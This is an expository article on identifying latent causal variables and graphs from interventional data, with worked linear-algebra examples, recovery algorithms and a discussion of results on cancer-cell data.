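# Identifying latent causal variables from interventional environments

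## Hidden causes, mixed observations and interventions

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning and statistics that tries to recover hidden, causally related variables from data that mix them together, such as the pixels of an image or the activity levels of thousands of genes. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with two balls in a box, where the position of Ball 1 limits where Ball 2 can lie. A computer draws each scene as an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so four hidden numbers, two coordinates for each ball, determine 12,288 visible ones. The learner receives only the images and has to recover the four coordinates and find out which influence which.

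Looking for causes and effects among pixels does not work, since changing a pixel's color does not move the object it depicts. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that intervening on a single pixel is not meaningful outside toy problems, and that the background of a scene occupies different pixels in different images. Gene data pose the same difficulty. When a group of genes switches on together to serve one biological process, the process may be a better causal variable than any single gene.

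Independent component analysis, an older technique, also unmixes signals, but it assumes that the hidden sources are statistically independent. Two balls are not independent if one constrains the other. Moran and Aragam trace the current form of the problem, in which both the hidden variables and their causal relations are unknown, to work by Silva and colleagues in 2006.

### From positions to pixels

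A latent variable is a hidden quantity that generates the data and that nobody observes directly. There are d of them. In the picture d is 4, but two are enough to follow the argument: Z₁, the height of Ball 1, and Z₂, the height of Ball 2. A structural causal model gives each latent variable an equation,

Zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Zᵢ, εᵢ),

where εᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in every other equation. Ball 1's height has no cause among the latent variables, so Z₁ = ε₁. Ball 2's height is Z₂ = f₂(Z₁, ε₂). Each equation determines a causal mechanism, which is the probability distribution of one variable given its direct causes, and the product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution of the latent variables. The latent graph has an arrow from every direct cause (a "parent") to its effect (a "child") and contains no loops. For the two heights it is the single arrow Z₁ →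 Z₂.

The mixing function g is the fixed map that turns the latent variables into the observed data, X = g(Z). In the example with the balls, g is the program that draws the image. The theorems usually require g to be invertible, meaning that two different arrangements of the balls never produce the same image. If one ball were completely hidden behind the other, no method could recover its exact position from that image.

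An environment is one dataset drawn under one setting of the causal mechanisms, with the mixing function g unchanged. In the observational environment, every mechanism is in its original state. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) stress in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that datasets constrain each other because they share g and most mechanisms, and that a learner would learn nothing from datasets that could differ in arbitrary ways.

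Each environment provides a separate set of images, and no image in one set is paired with an image in another that shows the same scene after a change. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, solved a version of the problem using such before-and-after pairs. Pairs carry more information but are harder to collect, and Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, consider unpaired data more realistic in biology.

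### Three ways to intervene

An intervention replaces the mechanism of at least one latent variable, its target. Suppose the target is Ball 2's height. A soft intervention changes how the height depends on Ball 1 without ending the dependence, for example by making Ball 1 constrain Ball 2 less tightly. A perfect intervention removes the arrow from Ball 1, so Ball 2's height varies at random over the whole box regardless of where Ball 1 is. A do-intervention sets the height to one fixed value, so Ball 2 sits at the same level in every image of that environment while the other coordinates still vary.

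Papers use different names for the same types of intervention. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls perfect interventions "hard". *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) uses "hard" only for do-interventions and "soft" for every intervention that leaves the target random, including perfect ones.

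Perfect interventions allow stronger theorems, but laboratory interventions are often soft. Ng and colleagues give RNA interference and gene activation with the CRISPR editing tool as examples of soft ones. Interventions can also be single-node, changing exactly one mechanism, or multi-node, changing several at once. To apply their single-node model to cells exposed to small molecules, Squires and colleagues have to assume that each molecule disturbs only one cellular mechanism. They do not expect this to hold for all molecules and suggest filtering for selective ones.

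### What the data can settle

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its unknown parts fits the data. This definition assumes unlimited data, so that the learner knows the exact distribution of images in every environment. It does not cover how many images are needed to estimate the model.

Complete uniqueness is impossible for latent variables. Suppose that the true model lists Ball 1 first and measures heights in centimetres. A rival lists Ball 2 first and measures in inches, and its drawing program begins by restoring the order and converting the units. Both models produce the same images. In symbols, for any such relabelling φ,

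X = g(Z) = (g ∘ φ⁻¹)(φ(Z)),

so the mixing function absorbs whatever φ does. If g may be nonlinear, φ can also stretch each scale unevenly, for instance by replacing a height with its logarithm. More interventions do not help. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for every intervention on the true variables the rival has a matching intervention, on equally many variables, that yields the same observations.

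The best attainable result is therefore to identify the latent variables up to permutation and scaling, meaning that every model that fits all the data has the same latent variables apart from their order and units. Without the units, nobody can predict the effect of an intervention in absolute numbers. But the strength of each causal influence, measured in information-theoretic terms, is the same in all these models.

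The graph is a separate unknown. Even the exact joint distribution of the two heights does not determine the arrow's direction, because p(z₁)p(z₂ | z₁) and p(z₂)p(z₁ | z₂) are the same distribution. Moran and Aragam therefore distinguish statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables and the mixing function, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph, and neither implies the other.

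Some theorems guarantee less than identification up to permutation and scaling. In the result of Ng and colleagues, which allows soft interventions, each recovered variable may still mix the true variable with its surrounding parents. A surrounding parent of a latent variable is a parent that is also a parent of all that variable's children. Ball 2's height has no children, so its parent, Ball 1's height, is automatically a surrounding parent. The learner may therefore recover a function of both heights instead of Ball 2's height alone.

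### A rival model without causal arrows

One observational dataset fails even in the simplest case, in which every causal equation is linear and the mixing is a matrix G. Collect the strengths of the arrows in a matrix A. Then two lines turn any causal model into a model with independent latent variables:

Z = AZ + ε, hence Z = (I − A)⁻¹ε.

X = GZ = Ĝε, with Ĝ = G(I − A)⁻¹.

The rival treats the noise terms ε as the latent variables and Ĝ as the mixing matrix. It has no arrows at all, and it reproduces every observation exactly. Squires and colleagues, from whom this construction comes, also give a numerical case. Renumbered so that the cause comes first, it reads:

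| | Latent variables | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Z₁ = ε₁, Z₂ = −Z₁ + ε₂ | X₁ = 2Z₁ − 2Z₂, X₂ = −Z₁ + 2Z₂ |
| Rival | Z₁ = ε₁, Z₂ = ε₂ | X₁ = 4Z₁ − 2Z₂, X₂ = −3Z₁ + 2Z₂ |

When each noise term has variance 1, both models give X₁ a variance of 20, X₂ a variance of 13 and the pair a covariance of −16. In another environment, an intervention on the cause cuts the variance of ε₁ to 1/4. Both models then give X₁ a variance of 8, X₂ a variance of 6.25 and the pair a covariance of −7, so adding this environment doesn't rule out the rival model.

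A perfect intervention on the effect, Z₂, rules out the rival model with independent variables. Once Z₂ no longer depends on Z₁, the rival can match the new data only if its second variable becomes the sum Z₁ + Z₂, which depends on its first. The intervention would then have to add an arrow to the rival, but the definitions allow interventions only to alter or remove arrows. The intervention on Z₂ must remove the arrow from Z₁, because, as von Kügelgen and colleagues observe, soft interventions that only replace the noise in an equation do not rule out the independent rival. In the linear case, observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent variable are enough to rule out every rival.

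If the noise is Gaussian, observational data do not even determine the rival model with independent latent variables. Rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so infinitely many mixing matrices fit the data equally well.

Nonlinear mixing widens the choice further. A common way to learn latent variables from images is to train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder redraws the image from them. Ahuja and colleagues note that an autoencoder can redraw every image perfectly without recovering the true latent variables. Any invertible map can scramble the encoder's output, and if the decoder first undoes the scrambling, the images come out as before. But each of the scrambled numbers may depend on both balls, and so correspond to nothing in the scene.

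### Why observed variables are easier

Ordinary causal discovery starts from measured variables, such as blood pressure and weight, and only the graph is unknown. Even then, observational data leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. A single intervention is enough to determine the direction between two measured variables with no hidden common cause, but the numerical case above shows that it may not be enough for two latent variables. In general, according to Squires and colleagues, the worst case requires d − 1 single-node interventions if the variables are observed and d if they are latent.

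The one extra experiment matters less than what the learner must be told about the intervention targets. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) proves that when the variables are observed and observational data are available, knowing the targets does not change the identifiability of the graph. The learner can check which conditional distributions of the measured variables changed. With latent variables, the learner must choose a representation before making this check, and the same change can appear in a different variable under a different representation.

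### Four grades of information about targets

Known targets specify which latent variable each environment changes, while coupled targets specify only which environments share a target. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that coupled targets can arise when an experimenter runs the same set-up twice with different parameters and can be confident that both runs act on the same variable, even without knowing which one. With hidden targets, the learner has neither kind of information, though there may still be a guarantee that each environment changes just one variable. An unlabeled environment shift comes without that guarantee, so the learner has no information on which mechanisms changed or how many.

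Liang and colleagues illustrate the first three grades with a textbook graph in which clouds influence a sprinkler and rain, which both wet the grass. Each of five datasets results from an intervention on one variable. The last three columns show, for each grade, one assignment of targets that the learner cannot rule out in advance.

| Dataset | True target | Known | Coupled | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
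| 1 | clouds | clouds | sprinkler | sprinkler |
| 2 | clouds | clouds | sprinkler | rain |
| 3 | sprinkler | sprinkler | wet grass | wet grass |
| 4 | rain | rain | clouds | wet grass |
| 5 | wet grass | wet grass | rain | wet grass |

Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-node interventions, knowing which environments share a target (coupled targets) is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the latent variables. The learner can group the environments by shared target, number the groups, and use the numbers as names for the variables. Fully known targets add only the right names, which removes the ambiguity of order. Those names are informative if they refer to something the learner already has, such as a position in a known graph. Otherwise, as von Kügelgen and colleagues remark, when each environment changes a different variable, one could name every variable after its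 environment and declare the targets known.

How much harder identification becomes when targets are hidden rather than coupled depends on the mixing. Under linear mixing, Squires and colleagues can compute from the data which environments share a target, so the learner doesn't need to be told. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) also treats general mixing, where it uses two perfect interventions per variable and has to distinguish coupled pairs of environments from uncoupled ones. For arbitrary mixing, Liang and colleagues show that the latent variables are not identifiable if the learner must allow for every assignment of targets, including the one in the last column.

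*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) gives two reasons why unlabeled shifts are even harder. A learner that does not know how many variables changed cannot simply match environments to variables one by one, and many existing methods depend on only one mechanism changing at a time. Yet unlabeled shifts may be the usual situation outside the laboratory. Ng and colleagues argue that targets are often unknowable in practice, for example in biology and robotics, because the variables are latent, and that real environments can change several mechanisms together. According to *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026), most identifiability theorems still assume a single-node intervention on every latent variable.

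The same question arises when a system is trained in environments where the latent variable its designer wants it to pursue (the goal feature) varies together with another latent variable (the proxy). The training data are then consistent with the system pursuing either one. The theorems are relevant to which further environments would separate the two, and to whether anyone must know which of them changed.

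## Linear causes and linear mixing: one intervention per latent variable

The rival model with independent variables still fit the data after an intervention on the cause, but not after a perfect intervention on the effect. Squires and colleagues prove the general theorem for linear causal equations and linear mixing. Their proof uses only variances and covariances, so it covers Gaussian noise, and it also provides a recovery algorithm.

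Linear mixing means that every observed variable is a weighted sum of the latent variables. The picture of the two balls does not fit this assumption, because a pixel does not brighten in proportion to a ball's height. Gene activity is a more plausible case, since a process in the cell may increase the activity of some genes and decrease that of others roughly in proportion to its strength.

### The model and the two theorems

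Take the causal equation of each latent variable, solve it for the noise term and divide by the noise's standard deviation. The result is a vector of d independent noise terms with variance 1,

ε = BₖZ,

where k numbers the environments and k = 0 is the observational one. Row i of the matrix Bₖ is the mechanism of Zᵢ, and its only nonzero entries belong to Zᵢ and its direct causes. A single-node intervention on Zᵢ changes row i and no other row. If the intervention is perfect, the new row has a single nonzero entry, the one for Zᵢ itself.

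The observed variables X are a linear mixing of the latent variables Z, written X = GZ. There must be at least as many observed variables as latent ones, and G must have full rank, so that some matrix H recovers the latent variables as Z = HX. Squires and colleagues fix the units of the latent variables by convention, setting the largest coefficient in each row of H to 1. They also exclude soft interventions that change only the size of the noise in a latent variable that has causes.

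By their Theorem 1, one soft intervention per latent variable determines which variables are ancestors (direct or indirect causes) of which, and one perfect intervention per latent variable determines every arrow in the graph. By Theorem 2, perfect interventions also make H, the matrices Bₖ and the targets unique, apart from renumberings of the latent variables that respect the causal order. According to the paper, an earlier theorem by Liu and colleagues required 2d perfect interventions in this setting and a graph with no more arrows than variables.

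### The rank argument

The proof works with the precision matrix Θₖ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of X in environment k. (With more observed than latent variables the covariance matrix has no inverse, and a generalized inverse takes its place.) Since ε = BₖHX, the precision matrix is a sum with one term per mechanism:

Θₖ = (BₖH)ᵀ(BₖH) = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + … + r_d r_dᵀ.

The vector rᵢ holds the coefficients that turn the observed variables into the i-th noise term. An intervention on Zᵢ replaces rᵢ with a new vector r′ᵢ. All the other terms cancel in the difference from the observational environment, which leaves

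Θₖ − Θ₀ = r′ᵢr′ᵢᵀ − rᵢrᵢᵀ.

The rank of this matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. If Zᵢ has no causes, its noise is a rescaled Zᵢ before and after the intervention, so both vectors are multiples of hᵢ, the row of H that computes Zᵢ, and the matrix has rank 1. If Zᵢ has causes, rᵢ combines hᵢ with the rows of those causes, while r′ᵢ combines them in different proportions or contains hᵢ alone. The two vectors then point in different directions, so the matrix has rank 2. The learner can therefore tell whether the target of an intervention has causes before knowing which variable the target is.

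The covariance matrices also change by rank 1 or 2, but in less useful directions. A change in covariance reflects every path by which a disturbance travels from the target to the observed variables, including paths through other latent variables. In *Tensor-based second-order causal discovery*, Ouyang, Wang and Seigal (2026) apply the same decomposition to measured variables and prefer precision matrices because each mechanism's vector then stays fixed unless someone intervenes on that mechanism.

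### The two-variable example

The numerical example in the previous section has a cause Z₁ and an effect Z₂ = −Z₁ + ε₂, with observations X₁ = 2Z₁ − 2Z₂ and X₂ = −Z₁ + 2Z₂. Inverting the mixing gives Z₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Z₂ = X₁/2 + X₂, the two formulas the learner has to find. The table adds a third environment to the paper's two, a perfect intervention that gives the effect a variance of 1. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

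| Environment | Covariance | Precision | Change in precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | [20, −16; −16, 13] | [3.25, 4; 4, 5] | | |
| Intervention on the cause | [8, −7; −7, 6.25] | [6.25, 7; 7, 8] | [3, 3; 3, 3] | 1 |
| Perfect intervention on the effect | [8, −6; −6, 5] | [1.25, 1.5; 1.5, 2] | [−2, −2.5; −2.5, −3] | 2 |

The rival's two independent variables are Z₁ and the sum Z₁ + Z₂, which equals 3X₁/2 + 2X₂. Their covariance is 0 in the first two environments, which the rival fits, but 1 in the third. No single-node intervention on the rival could produce this change. Neither of its variables has a cause, so any such intervention would change the precision matrix by a matrix of rank 1, whereas the actual change has rank 2.

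The rank-1 change in the second environment also identifies the cause. The matrix [3, 3; 3, 3] is 3 times the outer product of the vector (1, 1) with itself, so the variable that changed is X₁ + X₂, which is Z₁. The factor 3 is the increase in the inverse variance of Z₁, from 1 to 4.

The learner finds the effect by subtracting the cause's term from the precision matrix of the third environment. The only multiple of [1, 1; 1, 1] whose subtraction leaves a matrix of rank 1 is [1, 1; 1, 1] itself. The remainder, [0.25, 0.5; 0.5, 1], is the outer product of (1/2, 1) with itself, so the second latent variable is X₁/2 + X₂. The same subtraction in the observational environment leaves the outer product of (3/2, 2) with itself. This vector gives the combination 3X₁/2 + 2X₂, which equals Z₁ + Z₂. That sum is the noise term of the effect, so the learner also recovers the causal equation Z₂ = −Z₁ +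 ε₂.

### The recovery algorithm

For d variables, Squires and colleagues organise the same calculation as follows.

1. **Find the sources.** Compute Θₖ − Θ₀ for every intervention. Wherever the rank is 1, the target has no causes, and the direction of the matrix is the target's row of H, up to scale.
2. **Project them out.** Remove the directions found so far from all remaining differences. If a difference now has only one direction left, the learner has already found all the direct causes of its target. Record that direction, and repeat until every environment has its place.
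3. **Read off the ancestors.** For each newly placed variable, test the earlier ones in turn by leaving that one's direction in place and removing the others. If only one direction still remains, drop the earlier variable from the list of candidate ancestors. The variables left on the list, together with their own ancestors, are the ancestors of the new variable.
4. **Recover the mixing.** The directions from step 2 are perpendicular to those of the variable's ancestors, so most of them are not yet rows of H. Express every precision matrix in these directions and take its triangular square root (the Cholesky factor). The factor of environment k differs from the observational one in a single row, which identifies the target. After a perfect intervention this row computes the target alone, so it gives the target's row of H up to scale.
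5. **Recover the arrows.** With H complete, a second triangular square root gives B₀. Its entries are the strengths of the arrows and the sizes of the noise, and a zero means that there is no arrow.

In the two-variable example, step 2 gives the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the cause's direction, (1, 1). Step 4 turns (1, −1) into (1/2, 1).

The chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ shows why the recovered order is correct. The three differences have ranks 1, 2 and 2. Removing the direction of Z₁ reduces the second difference to one direction but leaves the third with two, because the third contains only the rows of Z₂ and Z₃. So Z₂ comes next, and then Z₃. An additional arrow from Z₁ to Z₃ would not change any of these ranks, so until step 5 the learner knows only that Z₁ is an ancestor of Z₃.

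### Why d interventions are necessary

Suppose that a latent variable Zᵢ has causes but no effects, and that no environment targets it. Its mechanism never changes, so its noise term is the same combination of the observed variables in every environment. A rival model can have this noise term in place of Zᵢ, with no arrows into it and everything else unchanged. The rival model fits all the data, but one of its latent variables is different and so is its ancestor order. With two balls, the original model's variable would be Ball 2's height, and the rival's would be the difference between that height and the height predicted from Ball 1's. This construction is Proposition 5 of Squires and colleagues, and it works for any d.

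The bound is a worst case, since a lucky choice of targets can settle more. If the two-variable example has an intervention only on the effect, rank 2 already establishes that the target has a cause, and with it the graph. Squires and colleagues report preliminary computations suggesting that the mixing stays open even then. The example confirms this. Consider the variables

(2X₁ + 3X₂)/√5 and (3X₁/2 + X₂)/√5.

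Like Z₁ and Z₂, they have variances 1 and 2 and covariance −1 without an intervention, and variances 1 and 1 and covariance 0 after the perfect intervention on the effect. If the noise is Gaussian, no amount of data from these two environments can distinguish the two pairs. An intervention on the cause does distinguish them, because the resulting change in precision points along X₁ + X₂ rather than along 2X₁ + 3X₂.

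The count of d leaves out the observational environment, which the learner also needs. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* constructs two different models, each with two latent variables, that produce the same data under a perfect intervention on either variable. The learner therefore needs d + 1 environments in total.

### The price of an unknown mixing

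If the mixing is known, the learner can compute the latent variables and treat them as measured. One fewer intervention than there are latent variables is then enough. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments, each randomizing one variable, suffice to find all arrows among N measured variables when N is greater than 2, and that no strategy can guarantee success with fewer.

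Their argument considers the variables in pairs. An experiment that randomizes exactly one member of a pair shows whether the other responds. An experiment that randomizes neither shows whether the two are directly linked. One experiment of each kind is enough to determine the causal relation between the two variables, and so are two experiments of the first kind that each randomize a different member. No experiment has to randomize the last variable, because the experiments on the others already determine its relation to each of them.

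Ouyang and colleagues arrive at the same number from precision matrices. Their variables are measured and their targets known, and they require that no two variables have the same record of interventions across the environments. One variable may go without any intervention, so d − 1 single-node interventions are enough. If two variables go without, their records coincide and the direction of an arrow between them may stay open. (Environments with several targets each can make all the records different in far smaller numbers.)

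The difference between d − 1 and d comes from the variable without an intervention, Zᵢ, whose vector rᵢ is the same in every environment. If the variables are measured, the entries of rᵢ refer to them, and the learner can read off which arrows lead into Zᵢ. Under an unknown mixing, the entries refer to genes or sensor readings, and without an intervention on Zᵢ the learner cannot tell which part of rᵢ belongs to Zᵢ and which part belongs to its causes.

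### What soft interventions leave open

A soft intervention changes the proportions in which rᵢ mixes a variable with its causes, but it never isolates the variable. For example, if a soft intervention changes the effect's equation from Z₂ = −Z₁ + ε₂ to Z₂ = −3Z₁ + ε₂, the learner could equally take Z₂ + cZ₁ as the effect, for any number c, with an arrow strength of −1 + c before the intervention and −3 + c after it. A perfect intervention must make the arrow strength 0. Since it would give Z₂ + cZ₁ an arrow strength of c, c must be 0.

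Squires and colleagues show that one soft intervention per variable can also leave some arrows undetermined. For example, the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ with an additional arrow from Z₁ to Z₃ can produce the same data as the chain alone. The excluded interventions, which change only the noise of a variable that has causes, are even less informative. They change the length of rᵢ but not its direction, so the change in the precision matrix has rank 1 and the target looks like a variable without causes.

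*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) proves that no number of soft interventions determines all the parameters, even with non-Gaussian noise, which carries more information than covariances do. With one soft intervention per variable, how much the data reveal about the graph depends on the graph itself. The paper examines the eight graphs on four variables in which every variable is an ancestor of all later ones. Data generated by any of six of these graphs rule out the other two, but data generated by either of those two rule out none of the eight.

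More varied environments make it possible to recover the graph exactly. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2025) drop the requirement of single-node data, which they argue is easily violated in practice. They instead require the equation of a variable with m causes to take m + 1 linearly independent forms across the environments. With non-Gaussian noise and at least d environments, the graph is then unique, and each recovered variable mixes the true one at most with its surrounding parents. This distinguishes the chain from the chain with the additional arrow, because the equation of Z₃ can take three linearly independent forms if Z₃ has two causes, but only two if Z₃ has one.

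### Targets as an output

The user does not have to specify which variable each environment changes, because step 4 finds each environment's target as a row number. The learner can also compute most of the other preliminaries. The number of latent variables is the rank of any of the precision matrices. If the interventions are perfect, then except for coincidental parameter values, two environments share a target exactly when the difference between their precision matrices has rank 1.

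Squires and colleagues also propose a way to find the observational environment. For each environment, they add up the ranks of its differences from all the others, then choose the environment with the smallest total. This rule fails in the two-variable example because the observational environment and the intervention on the cause both have a total of 3. They tie because a difference between two-by-two matrices cannot have a rank above 2. In this example, the learner therefore has to know which environment is observational.

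The learner must also know that each environment has exactly one target. Lee and colleagues note that the rank argument fails with several targets, because variables without causes can then mix with variables that have causes. This can be partly checked from the data, since a difference of rank 3 or more would prove that an intervention had several targets. Squires and colleagues tested this check on 500 simulated models with one target per environment and 500 with two, using 2,500 samples, and it separated the groups much better than guessing. But a difference of rank 2 does not prove that there was only one target. If the latent variables are all independent, an intervention on two of them also changes the precision matrix by rank 2, just like an intervention on one variable that has causes.

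Uniqueness also does not guarantee that a latent model is "interventionally valid", which means roughly that its predictions about interventions match what the actions in question do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example that meets the assumptions of Squires and colleagues, so the latent model is unique up to order and scale, but the model is not interventionally valid. Guaranteeing validity requires further assumptions.

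### More latent than observed variables

The covariance method needs at least as many observed variables as latent ones. If two observed variables depend on four latent ones, each environment gives three numbers (two variances and a covariance), so the observational environment and four perfect interventions give 15. Even with the latent variables' units fixed, the model can have 18 unknowns (eight mixing coefficients, six arrow strengths and four new noise variances), so infinitely many models fit the same covariances.

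Leyes Carreno and colleagues obtain more equations from cumulants, a sequence of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance matrix. The third cumulant measures asymmetry, and the fourth depends on how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants after the second are zero, so the method requires non-Gaussian noise. In each environment the observations are a linear mixture of the noise terms, X = Aε. If aᵢ is the i-th column of A, the cumulant of order m is

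κₘ(X) = Σᵢ κₘ(εᵢ) aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ aᵢ (m factors).

For m = 2 this is the covariance matrix, and many different sets of columns give the same sum. At high enough orders, only one set of columns gives the sum, even if there are more latent than observed variables. An order of 3(d − 1) is enough if no two columns are parallel and the noise terms have nonzero cumulants of that order.

For each environment, this decomposition gives a matrix whose columns are the total effects of the noise terms on the observed variables, in arbitrary order. The learner then has to match the columns across environments. Relative to the observational environment, an intervention changes the length of the target's own column but not its direction. The columns of the target's ancestors change direction, because part of their effect passes through the target's equation. All other columns stay the same up to sign. The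 comparison therefore identifies the target and its ancestors, again without labels. The learner can compute the total effect of each ancestor on the target from the size of the change, and can then use all the total effects together to recover the individual arrows and the mixing. As in the covariance case, one perfect intervention per latent variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

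The method is harder to carry out than the covariance method. To match the columns of one environment, the general algorithm tries every order and every choice of signs, which is 645,120 combinations for seven latent variables. Leyes Carreno and colleagues tested it with five observed and two to seven latent variables, on 500 random models for each number of latent variables. It always found the correct graph with up to five latent variables. With six and seven, the median errors were 3.6 and 4.1, counting a missing or extra arrow as one and a reversed arrow as two. These graphs had about 11 and 16 arrows on average. When given the correct columns instead of the cumulants, the algorithm found every graph, so the errors came from decomposing the cumulants, not from the causal part of the calculation.

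### Simulations and cancer cells

With finite samples, no estimated matrix has a rank of exactly 1. Squires and colleagues therefore treat a matrix as having rank 1 if its largest squared singular value makes up at least 99 percent of the sum of all its squared singular values. The singular values measure the matrix's extent in each independent direction.

They tested this version on 500 random models at each sample size, from 2,500 to 250,000 samples. Each model had five latent and ten observed variables, and each possible arrow was present with probability 0.75. Each intervention was perfect and raised the target's noise variance from between 2 and 4 to between 6 and 8, to make the change easy to notice. As the samples grew, the median errors in H and B₀ fell, and the share of models with all five targets correct rose. The theorem predicts this for data that satisfy its assumptions, but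 the simulations do not establish how fast the errors shrink in general.

The real data came from about 90,000 lung cancer cells, in which experimenters had overexpressed 83 mutations of the cancer gene KRAS. Squires and colleagues first obtained a model with realistic parameters from data on ten of the mutations and 100 genes, using the normal gene as the observational environment. They then generated artificial datasets from that model and recovered the model from them. These datasets had between one million and 100 million samples, far more than the number of real cells.

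They then applied the method to all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes in a set related to cell growth. In the resulting graph, the mutations G12R, G12V, G13R, G13V and G12I target latent variables with many connections and several descendants. Earlier research had established that mutations at positions 12 and 13 of the KRAS protein drive cancer. Squires and colleagues also computed the latent variables for 589 lung cancer patients from another database. Five of the variables were associated with survival at a significance level of 0.1, after correction for multiple tests.

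These findings are compatible with the model but hardly test it. Nobody knows the true latent variables or arrows in these cells, so the graph cannot be checked against them. A latent variable can predict survival even if it mixes several causal variables. The agreement on positions 12 and 13 supports the view that mutations there have broad effects, but such effects would also appear if one mutation disturbed several mechanisms at once.

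The assumption that each mutation has a distinct target also went untested. The finite-sample algorithm sets the number of latent variables equal to the number of interventions and assigns each intervention a different target. It would therefore have returned 83 separate targets even if many of the mutations, which all alter the same protein, disturbed the same mechanism. The paper reports its rank check only for simulated data. The sample was also small, averaging about 1,070 cells per environment to estimate the relations among 83 genes, whereas the simulations used at least 2,500 samples for ten observed variables. Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory and say that both the theory and the method need further development to handle complex real data.

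## Recovering one latent variable by fixing its value

With linear mixing, recovering the whole model can take an intervention on every latent variable. Ahuja and colleagues prove a theorem that works for one variable at a time. If an environment holds a latent variable at a fixed value, the learner can recover that variable from the observational data and that single environment. The theorem also allows polynomial mixing, in which an observed variable can be a formula such as

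X₁ = 2 + Z₁ − 3Z₁Z₂ + Z₂².

The degree p of the mixing is the largest number of latent factors in any term, here 2. Ahuja and colleagues collect the coefficients in a matrix G, with one row per observed variable and one column per possible term, and require the columns to be linearly independent. This requires at least as many observed variables as possible terms, so four latent variables and degree 3 require at least 35. The joint values of the latent variables must also fill some region of d-dimensional space, however small.

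### What reconstruction alone settles

The learner first trains an autoencoder whose decoder is a polynomial of degree p and whose encoder can be any function. A polynomial decoder rules out most of the scramblings that an unrestricted decoder could undo.

Take one latent variable z, three observed variables and degree 2. Let ẑ be the encoder's output and H the decoder's coefficient matrix. If the autoencoder reproduces every observation, then

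H(1, ẑ, ẑ²)ᵀ = G(1, z, z²)ᵀ.

Since G is invertible, this equation gives both z and z² as polynomials in ẑ of degree at most 2. If z contained a term in ẑ², then z² would have degree 4, a contradiction. So z has degree 1 in ẑ, and ẑ = az + c for some numbers a and c.

The general proof counts degrees in the same way. If some Zᵢ were a polynomial of degree k ≥ 2 in the encoder's outputs, Zᵢᵖ would have degree kp, but the decoder has no terms above degree p. The encoder's outputs are therefore an affine function of the latent variables, ẑ = AZ + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The degree p need not be known in advance, because the learner can start from an upper bound and lower the degree until a decoder with linearly independent columns reconstructs the data.

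### One do-intervention isolates one variable

Now add an environment in which a do-intervention sets Zᵢ to a fixed value. The learner looks for a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs that has the same value for every observation in this environment. At least one exists, because Zᵢ itself is such a sum, up to a constant. Whatever sum the learner finds, it has the form

s = a₁Z₁ + a₂Z₂ + … + a_dZ_d + b.

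For any other latent variable Zⱼ, this environment has two observations that differ only in Zⱼ, by an amount θ. Their sums differ by aⱼθ. Since s is constant, aⱼθ = 0, so aⱼ = 0. The same argument applies to every latent variable except Zᵢ, so s = aᵢZᵢ + b. Here aᵢ cannot be zero, because A is invertible and the learner excludes the sum with all weights zero.

For example, suppose the encoder returns ẑ₁ = 2Z₁ + Z₂ + 1 and ẑ₂ = Z₁ − Z₂, and an environment sets Z₂ to 3. In that environment the outputs are 2Z₁ + 4 and Z₁ − 3, so ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ always equals 10. Across all the data, ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ = 3Z₂ + 1, which is Z₂ up to scale and shift.

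This proof doesn't depend on the distribution of the latent variables or the arrows between them, so the graph can have any form, including one with cycles. The learner doesn't need to know which variable was fixed or at what value. An intervention isn't strictly necessary either, because a subset of ordinary images that all have the same background colour works just as well for recovering the colour variable.

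The proof requires the other latent variables to vary in every direction while Zᵢ stays fixed. If fixing Ball 1's height also fixed Ball 2's, the learner could not tell the two heights apart. The theorem also does not identify the latent graph, and recovering all d variables this way requires a do-intervention on each.

### Using the range of a variable

Perfect and soft interventions leave the target random, so no weighted sum becomes constant. Ahuja and colleagues instead use the support, the set of values that variables can take, however often they take them. Two variables have independent support if every value of one can occur with every value of the other. Such variables can still be dependent. In one of the paper's simulations, two variables have opposite signs 90 percent of the time, but all four sign combinations occur and the support is a full rectangle.

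When the outputs mix the latent variables, their joint support is no longer a rectangle. For example, let Z₁ and Z₂ each range from −1 to 1 with independent support, and let the outputs be Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₂. The sum is close to −2 only if Z₂ is close to −1, so the support is missing the corner where the sum is close to −2 and the second output is close to 1. The same argument applies to any two weighted sums that share a latent variable, because an extreme value of one requires the shared variable to be at one end of its range, and some extreme value of the other requires it to be at the opposite end.

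If every pair of latent variables has bounded and independent support in the observational data, the learner can recover every variable up to order, scale and shift without any intervention. Independent component analysis requires full statistical independence to get the same result.

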